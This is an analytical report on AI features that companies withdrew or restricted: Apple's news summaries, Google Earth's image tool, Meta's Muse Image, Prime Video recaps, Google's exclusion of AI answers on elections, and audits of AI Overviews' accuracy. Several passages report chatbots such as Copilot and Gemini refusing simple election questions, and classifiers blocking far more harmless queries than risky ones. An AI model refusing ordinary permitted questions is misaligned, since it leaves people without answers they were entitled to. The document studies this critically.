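Apple's model had a lower share of poor notification summaries than the three other small models Apple compared it with. The next best, Google's Gemma-7B, had 12.9%. But an iPhone user's alternative to Apple's summary was to read the original alerts, which takes a few seconds, not to get a summary from Gemma. Suppose reading the originals is worth 0.95*b*, where *b* is the benefit of a correct summary, and a false headline does harm equal to 9*b*. By the formula for a feature that replaces something useful, a summary then has to be right more than 99.5% of the time to be worth showing.

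An average over all kinds of notification could also hide a problem with news. If news alerts made up 5% of the sample, that would be about 38 summaries. If one in ten of those gave a false headline, the overall share of poor summaries would rise by about half a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Apple didn't publish the share of news alerts in its sample or a separate result for them.

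### Suspension and return

The BBC complained in December, and Apple first responded on 6 January 2025. Apple said that the features were in beta, that receiving the summaries was optional, and that an update in the coming weeks would make clearer which text came from Apple Intelligence. Phone owners could decline the summaries, but the BBC, whose logo appeared beside the false headline, had no such choice. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) objected that a label "just transfers the responsibility to users". A label also defeats the purpose of the feature, since users who check every summary against the original alerts save no time.

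By 17 January, Apple had disabled summaries for all news and entertainment apps in the test versions of iOS 18.3, as BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported, and put summaries for other apps in italics. Silicon Republic reported that users would also be able to turn off summaries for individual apps from the lock screen. Because the suspension came in a software update, people without the test version presumably kept getting news summaries until they installed the finished version.

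RSF wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Taken literally, that would ban it permanently, since no generative model can meet that standard. Apple brought news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in summer 2025 and released them to everyone that September. A set-up screen lets users choose which categories of app to summarise. According to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*, only the news and entertainment category has a warning, which reads, in red, "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Each news summary also has a footer naming Apple Intelligence as its source.

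These terms show what changed about consent and labelling. It is harder to tell whether accuracy improved, because Apple published no error rate for news summaries before or after the suspension. When Apple presented its third generation of models in June 2026, it gave feature-level results for synthetic voices and dictation but none for notification summaries.

The non-profit AI Forensics has audited the underlying model from outside. Its *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that when the model was given 900 short, deliberately ambiguous social scenarios, 15% of its summaries made an association that wasn't in the text, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype. Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third of the size, made such unsupported associations in 6% of cases, so small size alone can't explain the result. In another test, with 70,000 ambiguous scenarios about people at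 work, 77% of summaries linked a pronoun to a specific person when the text had left it open.

The audit measured bias in scenarios designed to provoke failures, so its 15% figure is a poor guide to how often the model gets a BBC alert wrong. The researchers also accessed the model through Apple's tools for app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, and did not test live alerts. Still, they found that the model tends to fill in what a short text leaves out, and that kind of fault could produce the Mangione headline.

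### Fake satellite scenes in Google Earth

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator called Nano Banana 2 to the web version of Google Earth, its atlas of satellite and aerial photographs, and opened it to all web users at once. A user zoomed in on a place, clicked "Create image" and described a change, and the tool edited the view to match. Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)* suggests uses such as turning an empty lot into a park or adding bike lanes to a street.

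Journalists and researchers also made fake images with Google's satellite image editor. Henk van Ess, who teaches online research methods, asked it for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*). NPR made images of Iran's Kharg Island, the site of an oil terminal, on fire and the US Capitol flooded. An Axios reporter made images of missile sites in Iran and craters in an American air base (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026).

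Google said in its defence that it blocked harmful topics and put SynthID, an invisible watermark that its own software can detect, in every image. The images also carried a visible mark, and users could save them only in their own Google Earth projects. Google stressed that the images never appeared to other people in the main view.

These measures do little about screenshots. Tech Brew pointed out that the visible mark was easy to crop out and that finding the invisible one meant asking Gemini or using Google Lens, Google's image search tool. When van Ess posted a screen recording of a fake on X, a popular detector from another company gave it a 0.8% likelihood of being AI-generated.

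The critics' other argument was that investigators use Google Earth as a reference, often checking a photograph by matching its roads and buildings to satellite images. A fake made from Google Earth will match, because everything except the invented part is real. In a passage quoted by The Map Room's *Google Earth Goes Nano Bananas* (2026), van Ess described the invention as attached to genuine coordinates. He also feared that an official could dismiss a genuine picture of an atrocity as AI. Such an official does not need to use the tool and, in van Ess's words, only "needs everyone to know the tool exists".

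It's less clear how much harm the tool added. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that fake images of a damaged American base in Bahrain had already circulated early in the war with Iran, apparently made from Google Earth pictures with Google's AI. The new tool removed a few steps from that process. Its results also varied. In PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone*, some tanks were as big as buildings.

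Google withdrew the tool on 31 July, less than a day after launch. It acknowledged that people "uniquely trust" Google Earth and said it had seen screenshots that appeared to violate its policies (Hong, 2026, *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*). It planned to work on stronger guardrails.

An accuracy rate would have been useless here, because the user asks for something false and a more convincing result does more damage. Google needed only a small test of refusals. If the filter had stopped even half of all prompts like van Ess's, the chance of all four getting through would have been 1 in 16, and if it had stopped 90%, 1 in 10,000. Unlike a very rare failure, one that happens almost every time shows up in an afternoon of testing. Either nobody at Google tried such prompts, or somebody did and Google considered the results acceptable until the public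 saw them.

### Other people's faces on Instagram

Meta's image generator Muse Image, launched on 7 July 2026, let users create a picture of any adult with a public Instagram account by mentioning the account in Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta suggested using it for birthday cards and group trip memes. Account holders were included by default and had to find the right setting to opt out, and Meta didn't notify them when someone made a picture of them, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*.

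So people could choose whether to make pictures with the feature, but they could appear in other people's pictures unless they opted out. The consumer group Public Citizen called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to ask for consent first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out. Meta replied that it had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. These are meant to prevent abuse like that seen with Grok's image editing on X, but they don't help someone who objects to appearing in a stranger's friendly birthday card.

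On Friday 10 July, Meta withdrew the feature and wrote that it had "missed the mark", according to Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*. Meta kept Muse Image and more than 30 new effects for Instagram Stories. It may have dropped the feature rather than make it opt-in, as CAA had asked, because an opt-in version would have started with hardly any accounts to mention.

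As far as anyone has reported, the model worked as designed, and a perfect likeness would, if anything, have made the problem worse. The usual tests on live users would probably have missed it too, because they record what the person making the picture thinks, and those ratings could have been excellent, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Catching this kind of failure requires asking the people in the pictures, most of whom wouldn't have known they had anything to complain about because Meta didn't notify them.

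### A recap set in the wrong century

In November 2025 Amazon began testing Video Recaps on Prime Video. The software picked out a season's main plot points and combined clips, music and an AI voiceover into a short video for viewers about to start the next season. The test covered only five English-language series in the US, starting on living-room devices such as Fire TV, but the recaps were meant to appear automatically on a show's page, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Prime Video Quietly Removes AI-Generated Video Recaps Following Major Errors*.

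One of the five was *Fallout*. The recap placed the flashbacks of a character called the Ghoul in "1950s America", but they take place in 2077. The show's future looks like the 1950s, so software that relied on the clothes and cars could easily get the date wrong, though Amazon hasn't given a cause. The recap also misdescribed the final choice the Ghoul offers the heroine, Lucy. A viewer quoted by Thurrott complained that the wording, "die, or join him", made it sound as if he would kill her.

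That viewer posted both complaints on X on 24 November. Amazon had removed the recaps without notice by 12 December, days before the second season began. Slashdot's *Amazon Prime Video Pulls AI-Powered Recaps After Fallout Flub* (2025) quotes a report in The Verge that they had disappeared from all five shows. Some coverage, such as Advanced Television's *Prime Video scraps inaccurate Fallout AI recap* (2025), mentions only the *Fallout* video.

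Amazon's video recaps were the easiest of these features to check. Everyone who watched the *Fallout* recap saw the same video, whereas Apple's model writes a new summary for every stack of alerts. To check the recaps, Amazon needed only five people who knew the shows and a few minutes from each. The intended viewers were the least likely to spot the mistake because they had forgotten the plot.

### Speed and type of failure

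| Case | Type of failure | Time to withdrawal | Staged rollout | Could an accuracy threshold have caught it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's news summaries | False statements under a publisher's logo | About five weeks after the Mangione summary | Yes, by country and device | Yes, if Apple had measured news separately |
| Google Earth's image tool | Convincing fakes on request | Less than a day | No | No, but a test of refusals could have |
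| Muse Image's use of Instagram accounts | Lack of consent | Three days | Not reported | No |
| Amazon's recaps | False statements in a fixed video | At most 18 days after the first known complaint | Yes, five shows in one country | Yes, by watching the video |

The two features with a staged rollout took the longest to withdraw. With so few cases, this is probably a coincidence, but they show that staging by itself doesn't make a company react. Apple expanded to the UK after its US launch had already produced the Netanyahu error. Amazon's small test limited how many people saw the wrong date, but the video stayed up after a viewer had publicly listed its faults.

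Reproducibility seems to matter more. Anyone who doubted the reports about Google Earth could make a fake in a minute, and anyone with a public Instagram account could see that Meta had included it. An iPhone user who read about the Mangione summary could not reproduce it, so Apple could treat each screenshot as an isolated mistake for longer. Only Apple could have known the error rate.

The companies also had different ways to withdraw a feature. Google and Meta could switch one off on their own servers. Apple's summaries came from a model on the phone, and Apple announced their suspension as part of a software release. If Apple had no faster way to turn them off, it needed a higher launch threshold than a company that can withdraw a faulty feature within an hour.

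### What case reports leave out

Reports of withdrawn features can't show how often launches fail, or whether companies with strict thresholds do better than companies with lax ones, because features that launch without trouble rarely get a news story. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) links the Google Earth and Instagram withdrawals as part of a general retreat. They may be, but four withdrawals could come from 10 launches or from 400.

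Features that fail quietly are missing as well. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, Ryan Christoffel recalled seeing about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps on iOS 18. If 10 million people had the same experience (an invented number), that would be about 80 million inaccurate summaries in the two months or so between the Netanyahu error and the suspension. The BBC's two articles mention about seven, which involved world leaders, sports stars and large news organisations. A garbled summary of a hospital's message about an appointment time would have harmed its recipient more than the darts error did, but almost certainly no journalist would have heard about it.

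The withdrawal times have a similar bias because they cover only features that companies eventually withdrew. A faulty feature that is still up after years doesn't raise the average.

For the same reason, a lack of reported errors after a relaunch is weak evidence that the feature has been fixed. Christoffel found no reports of controversy a month after news summaries returned to all users, and could not recall spotting an error since. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* still found odd summaries in the test version. The model may well have improved, but users who have accepted a red warning have less reason to complain about a mistake, and journalists who have already written about false Apple headlines have less reason to write about another.

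## Which searches get no AI answer

A company can withhold AI answers from the queries most likely to go wrong without withdrawing the whole feature. Google generally requires that an AI answer add benefit and that confidence in it be high, and its March 2025 paper also describes special treatment for four types of query.

| Type of query | Google's stated treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics | Google aims to prevent overviews from appearing |
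| Current events and breaking stories | Overviews "may not appear" |
| Data voids, such as uncommon or nonsensical searches | Google tries to limit overviews |
| YMYL queries | Overviews can appear, but Google asks more of the supporting sources and often advises users to consult an expert or check the information |

Only the rule on sensitive, explicit and dangerous topics comes close to a ban. Google could show an overview for most breaking stories and still follow its rule on breaking news. The YMYL rule doesn't exclude any searches, so a parent who asks how much paracetamol a child can take may still get an AI answer. Google doesn't say whether its systems require more confidence in such an answer, as the cost-based rule would. It also doesn't publish any cut-offs, so "high confidence" could mean 80% or 99%.

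AI Mode relies partly on older classifiers, programs that sort queries into types. Search had used them for years to try to recognise queries from people who may be at risk of self-harm or who want explicit material. AI Mode aims to respond to such queries with links and existing search features.

Google limited automatic answers before it had AI Overviews. A search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" could return a featured snippet with the correct date of the assassination, as if Snoopy had done it. In 2022 Google trained its systems to better detect such false premises, and reported that featured snippets appeared 40% less often in these cases. The figure doesn't show how many good snippets were removed by mistake. Two years later, the question about how many rocks to eat, which also has a false premise, still got an AI Overview.

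### What 55,393 searches showed

Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran their searches from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Every day their software collected the queries that Google Trends listed as trending in the US across 19 categories and entered each one into Google.

Of the 55,393 queries, 13.7% got an overview. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word and 9.5% for the rest. It was 84.3% for "how" and 73.4% for "why", but only 47.9% for "who", probably because a name or a fact box often answers a "who" question. Longer queries also got overviews more often, with a rate of 58.1% for queries of six or more words and 3.4% for two-word queries.

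The rates for some of the categories were as follows.

| Category | Queries | Activation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 46.1% |
| Science | 1,560 | 39.9% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |
| Business and finance | 3,360 | 26.2% |
| Entertainment | 8,251 | 16.3% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 9.8% |
| Law and government | 2,924 | 9.6% |
| Travel and transport | 265 | 8.7% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |
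| Climate | 1,735 | 7.4% |
| Beauty and fashion | 142 | 3.5% |

Queries about health and finance, the two clearest YMYL subjects, got overviews about twice as often as the average query. This fits Google's description of YMYL as a stricter standard for sources rather than an exclusion. The health figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues consider the low rates for politics and law consistent with Google's stated caution on sensitive topics. They may be right, but sports queries triggered AI answers almost as rarely as political ones, and beauty queries did so even less often, though neither subject is sensitive. The form of the queries could explain much of the pattern, since many trending political searches are presumably just politicians' names. If 93% of the queries in a category had two words and 7% were questions, the study's average rates for those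 types would imply that about 7.7% get an AI answer, even without any rule about politics. A fairer test would compare political and sports queries of the same length and form, but the published results give category and length only separately.

The software ran each search in a fresh browser profile, with no cookies or search history, so the queries are comparable because earlier searches can't have influenced the results. But most people don't search this way, and Google may show overviews more or less often to someone who is signed in, which the study can't measure. The software also ran every search from data centres in Northern Virginia and identified its browser as Chrome on a Mac, so the rates may not hold for phones or other countries.

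Unlike a list that researchers invent, trending queries are real searches that many people make, but they are a poor sample of all Google searches. Sports made up 51% of them, and without sports the overall activation rate would have been 17.8%. Trending queries also lean towards news, where overviews may not appear, and a trending health query may be about a celebrity's illness rather than a symptom. Using its own list of queries, BrightEdge had found overviews on 63% of healthcare searches in June 2024. The gap between 63% and 26.6% is probably due more to differences between the two lists than to any change at Google.

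It is not possible to tell from a missing AI overview alone why Google didn't show one. Google may have excluded the topic, lacked confidence in the answer or judged that the links were enough. Some pages displayed the message "Can't generate an AI overview right now", which sounds more like a technical failure than a rule.

### Elections

Elections are one subject Google has openly excluded from AI answers. In December 2023 it announced limits on its chatbot's answers about them, starting in the US and India. *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* (Field) quotes the company as saying it did this "out of an abundance of caution on such an important topic". In August 2024, Google extended the restrictions to AI Overviews, image generation in Gemini and AI summaries of live chats on YouTube. They were still in place on US election day that November, when Gemini declined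 to discuss elections and political figures and suggested Google Search instead (Fortune, 2024).

Microsoft also restricted election answers in its chatbot, Copilot, which had given wrong information about elections in Germany and Switzerland. In June 2024, neither Copilot nor Google's Gemini would confirm that Joe Biden had won the 2020 presidential election, according to The Decoder. Google said Gemini avoided election results worldwide, and Microsoft planned to send some election questions to its search engine while it improved its AI.

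Despite its caution about politics, Google has shown AI overviews for political searches in some places. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre analysed more than 17,000 Google results from April to June 2025 for searches about elections, politicians, political issues and political news. They found overviews on these subjects, and the longest and most elaborate were on political issues.

States United, a US group that works on election administration, tested Google's AI answers to common voter questions, such as how to register, in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Its *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that the answers averaged about 225 words until 30 January 2026. From around 2 February, many consisted of nine words introducing a list of links. Summaries returned on a few days that month and then disappeared again, while spot checks on other subjects still produced them.

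The change was probably an exclusion, but it doesn't seem to have been a response to errors in these answers. States United had found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers in autumn 2025 and in none in early 2026. The number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6 per response. Mentions of the state's official election website fell from 55.6% of responses to zero, though this partly reflects the measure, because a bare list has no sentence that could recommend a site. When the researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, its answer cited accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. This isn't evidence of Google's reasons, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any information about the decision.

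By June, whether Google gave AI answers about elections depended on which of its products people used. In a quick test reported in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found that the default search page still omitted these answers, while AI Mode and the Gemini app gave them. People who got no overview could therefore click through to another Google model and ask it the same question.

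In September Google announced a different approach for the midterms. Richardson (2026), in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, wrote that AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini would show polling places and deadlines from official sources and live results from the Associated Press. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) confirms that the non-profit, which collects voting information from election offices, would supply it to the AI features. This makes sense for polling places, because an official database has the answer and the model only has to repeat it. Richardson didn't say whether Google had lifted the older exclusion for questions that no database can settle, such as how two candidates differ on taxes.

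Other companies disclosed less. Meta (2026) published a long statement on the midterms that covers political advertising, AI labels, voting reminders and the links to state government websites that Facebook shows when people search about elections. The statement does not cover which election questions the Meta AI assistant will answer. Bernard found no updated statement from Microsoft.

### How exclusions fail

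The simplest exclusion is a list of blocked queries. It works only for people who use the listed words, as the reworded liver-test searches showed in January 2026. If the two most popular wordings account for 40% of the searches on a question, blocking both leaves the other 60% unprotected.

A classifier can catch wordings that nobody has listed, but it makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose 20,000 of every million searches are about drug doses, and a company wants to withhold AI answers from all 20,000. The table compares two settings of a hypothetical classifier.

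| Setting | Dose queries it misses | Harmless queries it blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 95% of dose queries and wrongly blocks 3% of the rest | 1,000 | 29,400 |
| Catches 99% of dose queries and wrongly blocks 10% of the rest | 200 | 98,000 |

Even at the looser setting, most of the blocked queries are harmless, because harmless queries are so much more common. The stricter setting catches 800 more dose queries but also blocks 68,600 more harmless ones, or about 86 for each additional dose query caught. Under the cost-based rule, this is worthwhile only if answering a dose query does, on average, at least 86 times as much harm as answering a harmless one does good. That might be true for drug doses, but it probably isn't for most subjects that merely make a company nervous.

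Companies can avoid some mistakes by excluding a whole subject, such as elections, but this also blocks easy questions. Natalie Kerby of AI Forensics complained that Copilot sometimes wouldn't answer "really simple questions", such as when an election was happening or who the candidates were, according to Windows Central's *Unverified election claims from Microsoft's AI Chatbot ignite debate*. A search engine can look up these facts. Excluding them along with the contested questions saves the company some embarrassment, but voters lose answers that would mostly have been right.

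Missing answers can also affect some users more than others. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports an audit of seven AI products, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. In Spanish, 32% of responses to questions about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. These figures combine deliberate refusals with technical faults, so they don't prove that any company's exclusions are stricter in Spanish. But a classifier trained on fewer Spanish examples could easily have this effect without anyone intending it.

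### Prudence or hidden editing

Late on 27 October 2026, a week before the midterms, a Bluesky user posted a screenshot of Google's AI declining to answer who had won the 2020 presidential election. Others soon got the same result in AI Mode, which named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but referred people to official records for 2020. The writer Charles C. Mann entered two queries that differed only in the last digit of the year, and got an answer for 2024 but not for 2020 (Bickerton, 2026, *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*). Trump has always denied losing that election, so critics suspected a political favour. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather accused Google of having "specifically prevented" its AI from naming the winner.

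Google blamed a "technical gap" for AI Mode's failure to say who won the 2020 election. Its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or AP data and answers about older ones against historical records, and apparently neither check covered 2020. Google said the 2022 Senate races had the same problem. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports that AI Mode was naming Biden again by the evening of 28 October. Molloy's best guess is that the check failed and the system then defaulted to telling people to look it up.

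Some independent evidence supports Google's account. Minutes before posting the 2020 screenshot, the same user had posted one in which the AI gave no answer when asked whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election. Murkowski last ran in 2022, and a block meant to please Trump would hardly need to cover that question. However, journalists who connected through Canada, France or Taiwan got a direct answer about 2020, and Google didn't explain why. Either a check that runs only for American users or a decision to hide the answer from them would produce this pattern. Comparing nearly identical queries is a good way to show that a system treats them differently, but it can't show why, and Molloy's main complaint is that only Google knows the reason.

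The argument for prudence is that someone given the wrong voting deadline may lose their vote, and a correction after election day comes too late. In Gardner's October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained something outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Those figures cover all seven products, and Claude and Copilot did worst on voting questions, so the figures don't show that Google in particular needed an exclusion.

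Xu and colleagues interpret the variation between categories as "hidden editorial choices". They recommend that companies publish when and why AI answers appear, along with performance targets for each category. Their point holds even if every exclusion is sensible, because AI answers appear above the other results, so choosing which subjects get one affects what people read.

An exclusion isn't necessarily biased, though. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they test it for political bias, and doubts that this makes sense. Withholding answers about every election may be annoying, but it treats the parties alike, unlike withholding answers only about the election Trump lost. If nobody outside the company has seen the rule, outsiders may be unable to tell a fault in an even-handed rule from a partisan rule.

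The risk of manipulation is the strongest reason for secrecy, but it justifies hiding only Google's confidence cut-offs, not its list of excluded topics. If spammers knew exactly how confident Google's systems had to be before showing an overview, they could adjust their pages until they passed. Knowing that Google gives no AI answers about elections doesn't help anyone get a false claim into an AI answer. Google also announced its election restrictions in 2023 and 2024, so it can evidently disclose an exclusion when it wants to. A public list would have made the February 2026 change much easier to interpret.

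### A school district adds its own exclusion

Google withholds AI answers based on what people search for, but some American schools also want an exclusion based on who is searching. In September 2026 the school districts of New York and Los Angeles, the two largest in the country, announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI. Los Angeles had already turned off AI Mode on students' school devices, but AI Overviews still appeared in ordinary searches.

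In early November, Google announced that it would turn off Gemini and its search tools by default for schools and let administrators switch on the ones they wanted, but it refused to offer search without AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told The New York Times that if schools ban AI, students "will not have access to search". *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI features and keep the rest.

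On Friday 13 November, members of a parents' group called Schools Beyond Screens LA spoke at a meeting of the Los Angeles school board's AI committee. By Monday, AI Overviews had gone from students' school devices. The district, which has half a million students, made no announcement but later confirmed that it had temporarily suspended the feature to keep searches "age-appropriate and safe". *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the district used a third-party filter. Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly developed plug-ins to block the overviews.

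The district hasn't explained how its filter works. Most likely it removes the overview from the page after Google has sent it, which leaves the links untouched. Such a filter can stop working without warning because Google often changes the labels in the code of its results pages. Xu and colleagues had to design their software to look for the overview's icon and heading instead.

The block also casts doubt on Google's claim that it can't take AI out of search. The schools objected to the written answers, and if an outside company can hide those, Google could presumably stop sending them. The claim is true in one sense, because Google has used language models behind the scenes in Search for years.

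Accuracy was part of the argument. The non-profit Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, had rated both AI Overviews and AI Mode "unacceptable" for children, citing wrong answers and a failure to respond to signs of unsafe behaviour, according to Education Week (2026). But many parents and teachers worry more that students will let AI do their thinking. A lower error rate wouldn't satisfy them, since a student who copies a correct answer has still skipped the work. Google is testing a "guided learning" tool that takes students through a problem step by step, which addresses this worry more directly but still puts AI in the search.

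The Los Angeles school district also has bargaining power that an individual user lacks. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told the school board's committee, to applause.

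## Independent accuracy tests compared with company figures

The most precise figure Google has published for AI Overviews is its May 2024 rate of fewer than one policy violation per 7 million unique queries. That rate doesn't measure how often the overviews are wrong.

An overview that gives the wrong opening year for a museum doesn't break Google's content rules, so a system could get every such date wrong and still have a policy violation rate of zero. The advice to put glue in pizza sauce might count as harmful, but Google didn't say whether it had counted it as a violation.

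Google also didn't describe a systematic search for violations. It gave the figure right after saying it monitored feedback and outside reports, so the count may be mostly violations that people reported. If people report only one violation in 50, the true rate is 50 times higher, or about one in 140,000.

Counting unique queries instead of views also matters, because the resulting rate doesn't reflect how often people see a violation. Suppose people type 7 million different queries and see 70 million overviews, and one of those queries produces a violation. The violation accounts for 1 in 70 million views if one person typed the query and 1 in 1,000 if 70,000 people did, but the rate per unique query is 1 in 7 million either way. A rare query can also become common, as the question about eating rocks presumably did once the screenshots spread and curious people tried it.

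### What Oumi measured

The best-known estimate of ordinary mistakes comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024 for testing language models. A typical question is who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

Oumi's software entered the questions into Google, took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and downloaded the cited pages. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether the overview contained the right answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited sources supported each claim. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google answered the most complex questions with Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

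| Result | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | About 54% | 39% |

The top two rows appear in the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article. Oumi published the 39% figure. The 54% is the share of overviews that were correct (85%) multiplied by the share of those that were fully supported (63%). So the overviews became both more accurate and harder to check. Oumi also assessed individual claims in the newer version and found that the cited sources supported 67% of them.

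GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question, so nobody knows how many of the additional claims were true. These figures therefore don't mean that a third of the claims or 61% of the overviews were false. Errors can also come partly from the sources. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The overview cited a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

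Oumi suggests that Gemini 3 may make more unsupported claims because models that reason before answering tend to make more of them. Longer answers could have the same effect. If the sources support 95% of claims and the failures are independent, 77% of overviews with five claims will be fully supported, but only 54% of those with twelve. Oumi didn't publish the average number of claims in either round, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline longer answers explain.

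### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes". In a fuller statement to Ortiz, reported in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, the company objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark was old and full of errors, and that its questions didn't reflect what people search for.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, often because a question was ambiguous or reputable sources disagreed. The estimate is based on disagreements found when a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. If GPT-5 marked every overview wrong on the faulty questions, the accuracy on the sound ones would be 0.91/0.97, or about 94%. The error rate would fall from 9% to 6%, so by OpenAI's estimate the faults could explain about a third of the mistakes.

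*SimpleQA Verified*, a paper by Google researchers (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), also reports that 119 of SimpleQA's questions ask about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and that other answers were wrong or too precise. The researchers produced a cleaned version with 1,000 questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of each other on the two versions, and asked whether it was fair to criticize it for not testing Google on Google's own dataset.

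That reply is weaker than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on the original benchmark (55.1) and the revised one (55.6) partly because Google made the test harder again after cleaning it. The model's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 while Haas and colleagues were removing or correcting questions with conflicting sources. It fell to 55.6 after they discarded 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, to keep the test difficult.

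The objection about unrealistic questions is harder to settle. OpenAI kept a question only if at least one of four answers from its own models was wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that this raises the failure rate. But OpenAI designed the questions for models working from memory, and Oumi tested a system with a search engine. For such a system, some of OpenAI's other rules make the questions easier than ordinary ones. Every question has a single answer that doesn't change over time, and OpenAI's trainers had to find sources for it on at least two websites. Ordinary searches, such as those for advice about a sore throat or news of a strike that began this morning, may not meet these conditions. The true error rate for ordinary searches could be above or below 9%.

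Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid", but that outside evaluations are crucial because they avoid conflicts of interest. Oumi has its own interest, since its account of the study also advertises the platform it uses to build models like HallOumi.

Oumi replied that using AI to grade AI is universal in the field, including at Google, and that people had checked a small sample of the judgements. In a sample of 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones. Oumi doesn't define the two terms. If the 3% are supported claims that HallOumi wrongly marked as unsupported, an overview with ten well-supported claims has a 26% chance of failing. Such errors would hardly change the share of claims that passed (67%), but they could make the share of overviews that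 passed (39%) noticeably too low. Oumi gives no comparable figures for the model that judged correctness, which it calls GPT-5 in one passage and GPT-4 in another.

### Which overviews Oumi could test

When a search produced no overview, Oumi's software waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. Google is supposed to withhold an overview when its confidence in the answer is low. The retries may therefore have collected some overviews that most people asking the same question wouldn't have seen, and those were probably less accurate than average.

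Some evidence suggests that withheld overviews are worse. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) studied searches about pregnancy and baby care and found 157 overviews that Google had included in the page's code but hidden from the user. About 1% of the visible overviews had little relevance to the query, compared with 16% of the hidden ones. Some of the hidden overviews contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. Google's last check evidently removes some bad answers, so a test that bypasses it would understate the accuracy of what users see. However, retrying a search, as Oumi did, is different from reading hidden text, and Oumi hasn't reported how many of its overviews needed a retry.

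Oumi also examined only part of each source. Google's citation links often lead to a particular passage on a page. Oumi analysed an overview only if all its links did this and the software could find the passages. HallOumi++ then marked a claim as unsupported if the passages didn't back it up, even if the next paragraph on the page did. Oumi acknowledges that Google's system may have used other parts of the pages, or sources it never showed.

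These conditions must have reduced the sample, but Oumi doesn't say by how much. It describes the 91% as a share of the overviews it was "able to assess". The Times counted 5,380 cited sources. If all 4,326 searches had produced a usable overview, that would be only 1.2 sources per overview, and the one about Marley's museum had three. Oumi probably assessed far fewer than 4,326 overviews, unless the Times counted each source only once. Even a sample of 1,500 overviews would give a margin of error of only about 1.4 percentage points on the 91%, so sample size matters less than whether the usable overviews resembled the rest.

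The Decoder points out that Oumi didn't test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search links. Without that comparison, a 9% error rate can't show whether AI Overviews leave users better or worse informed.

### The 28% that wasn't about AI Overviews

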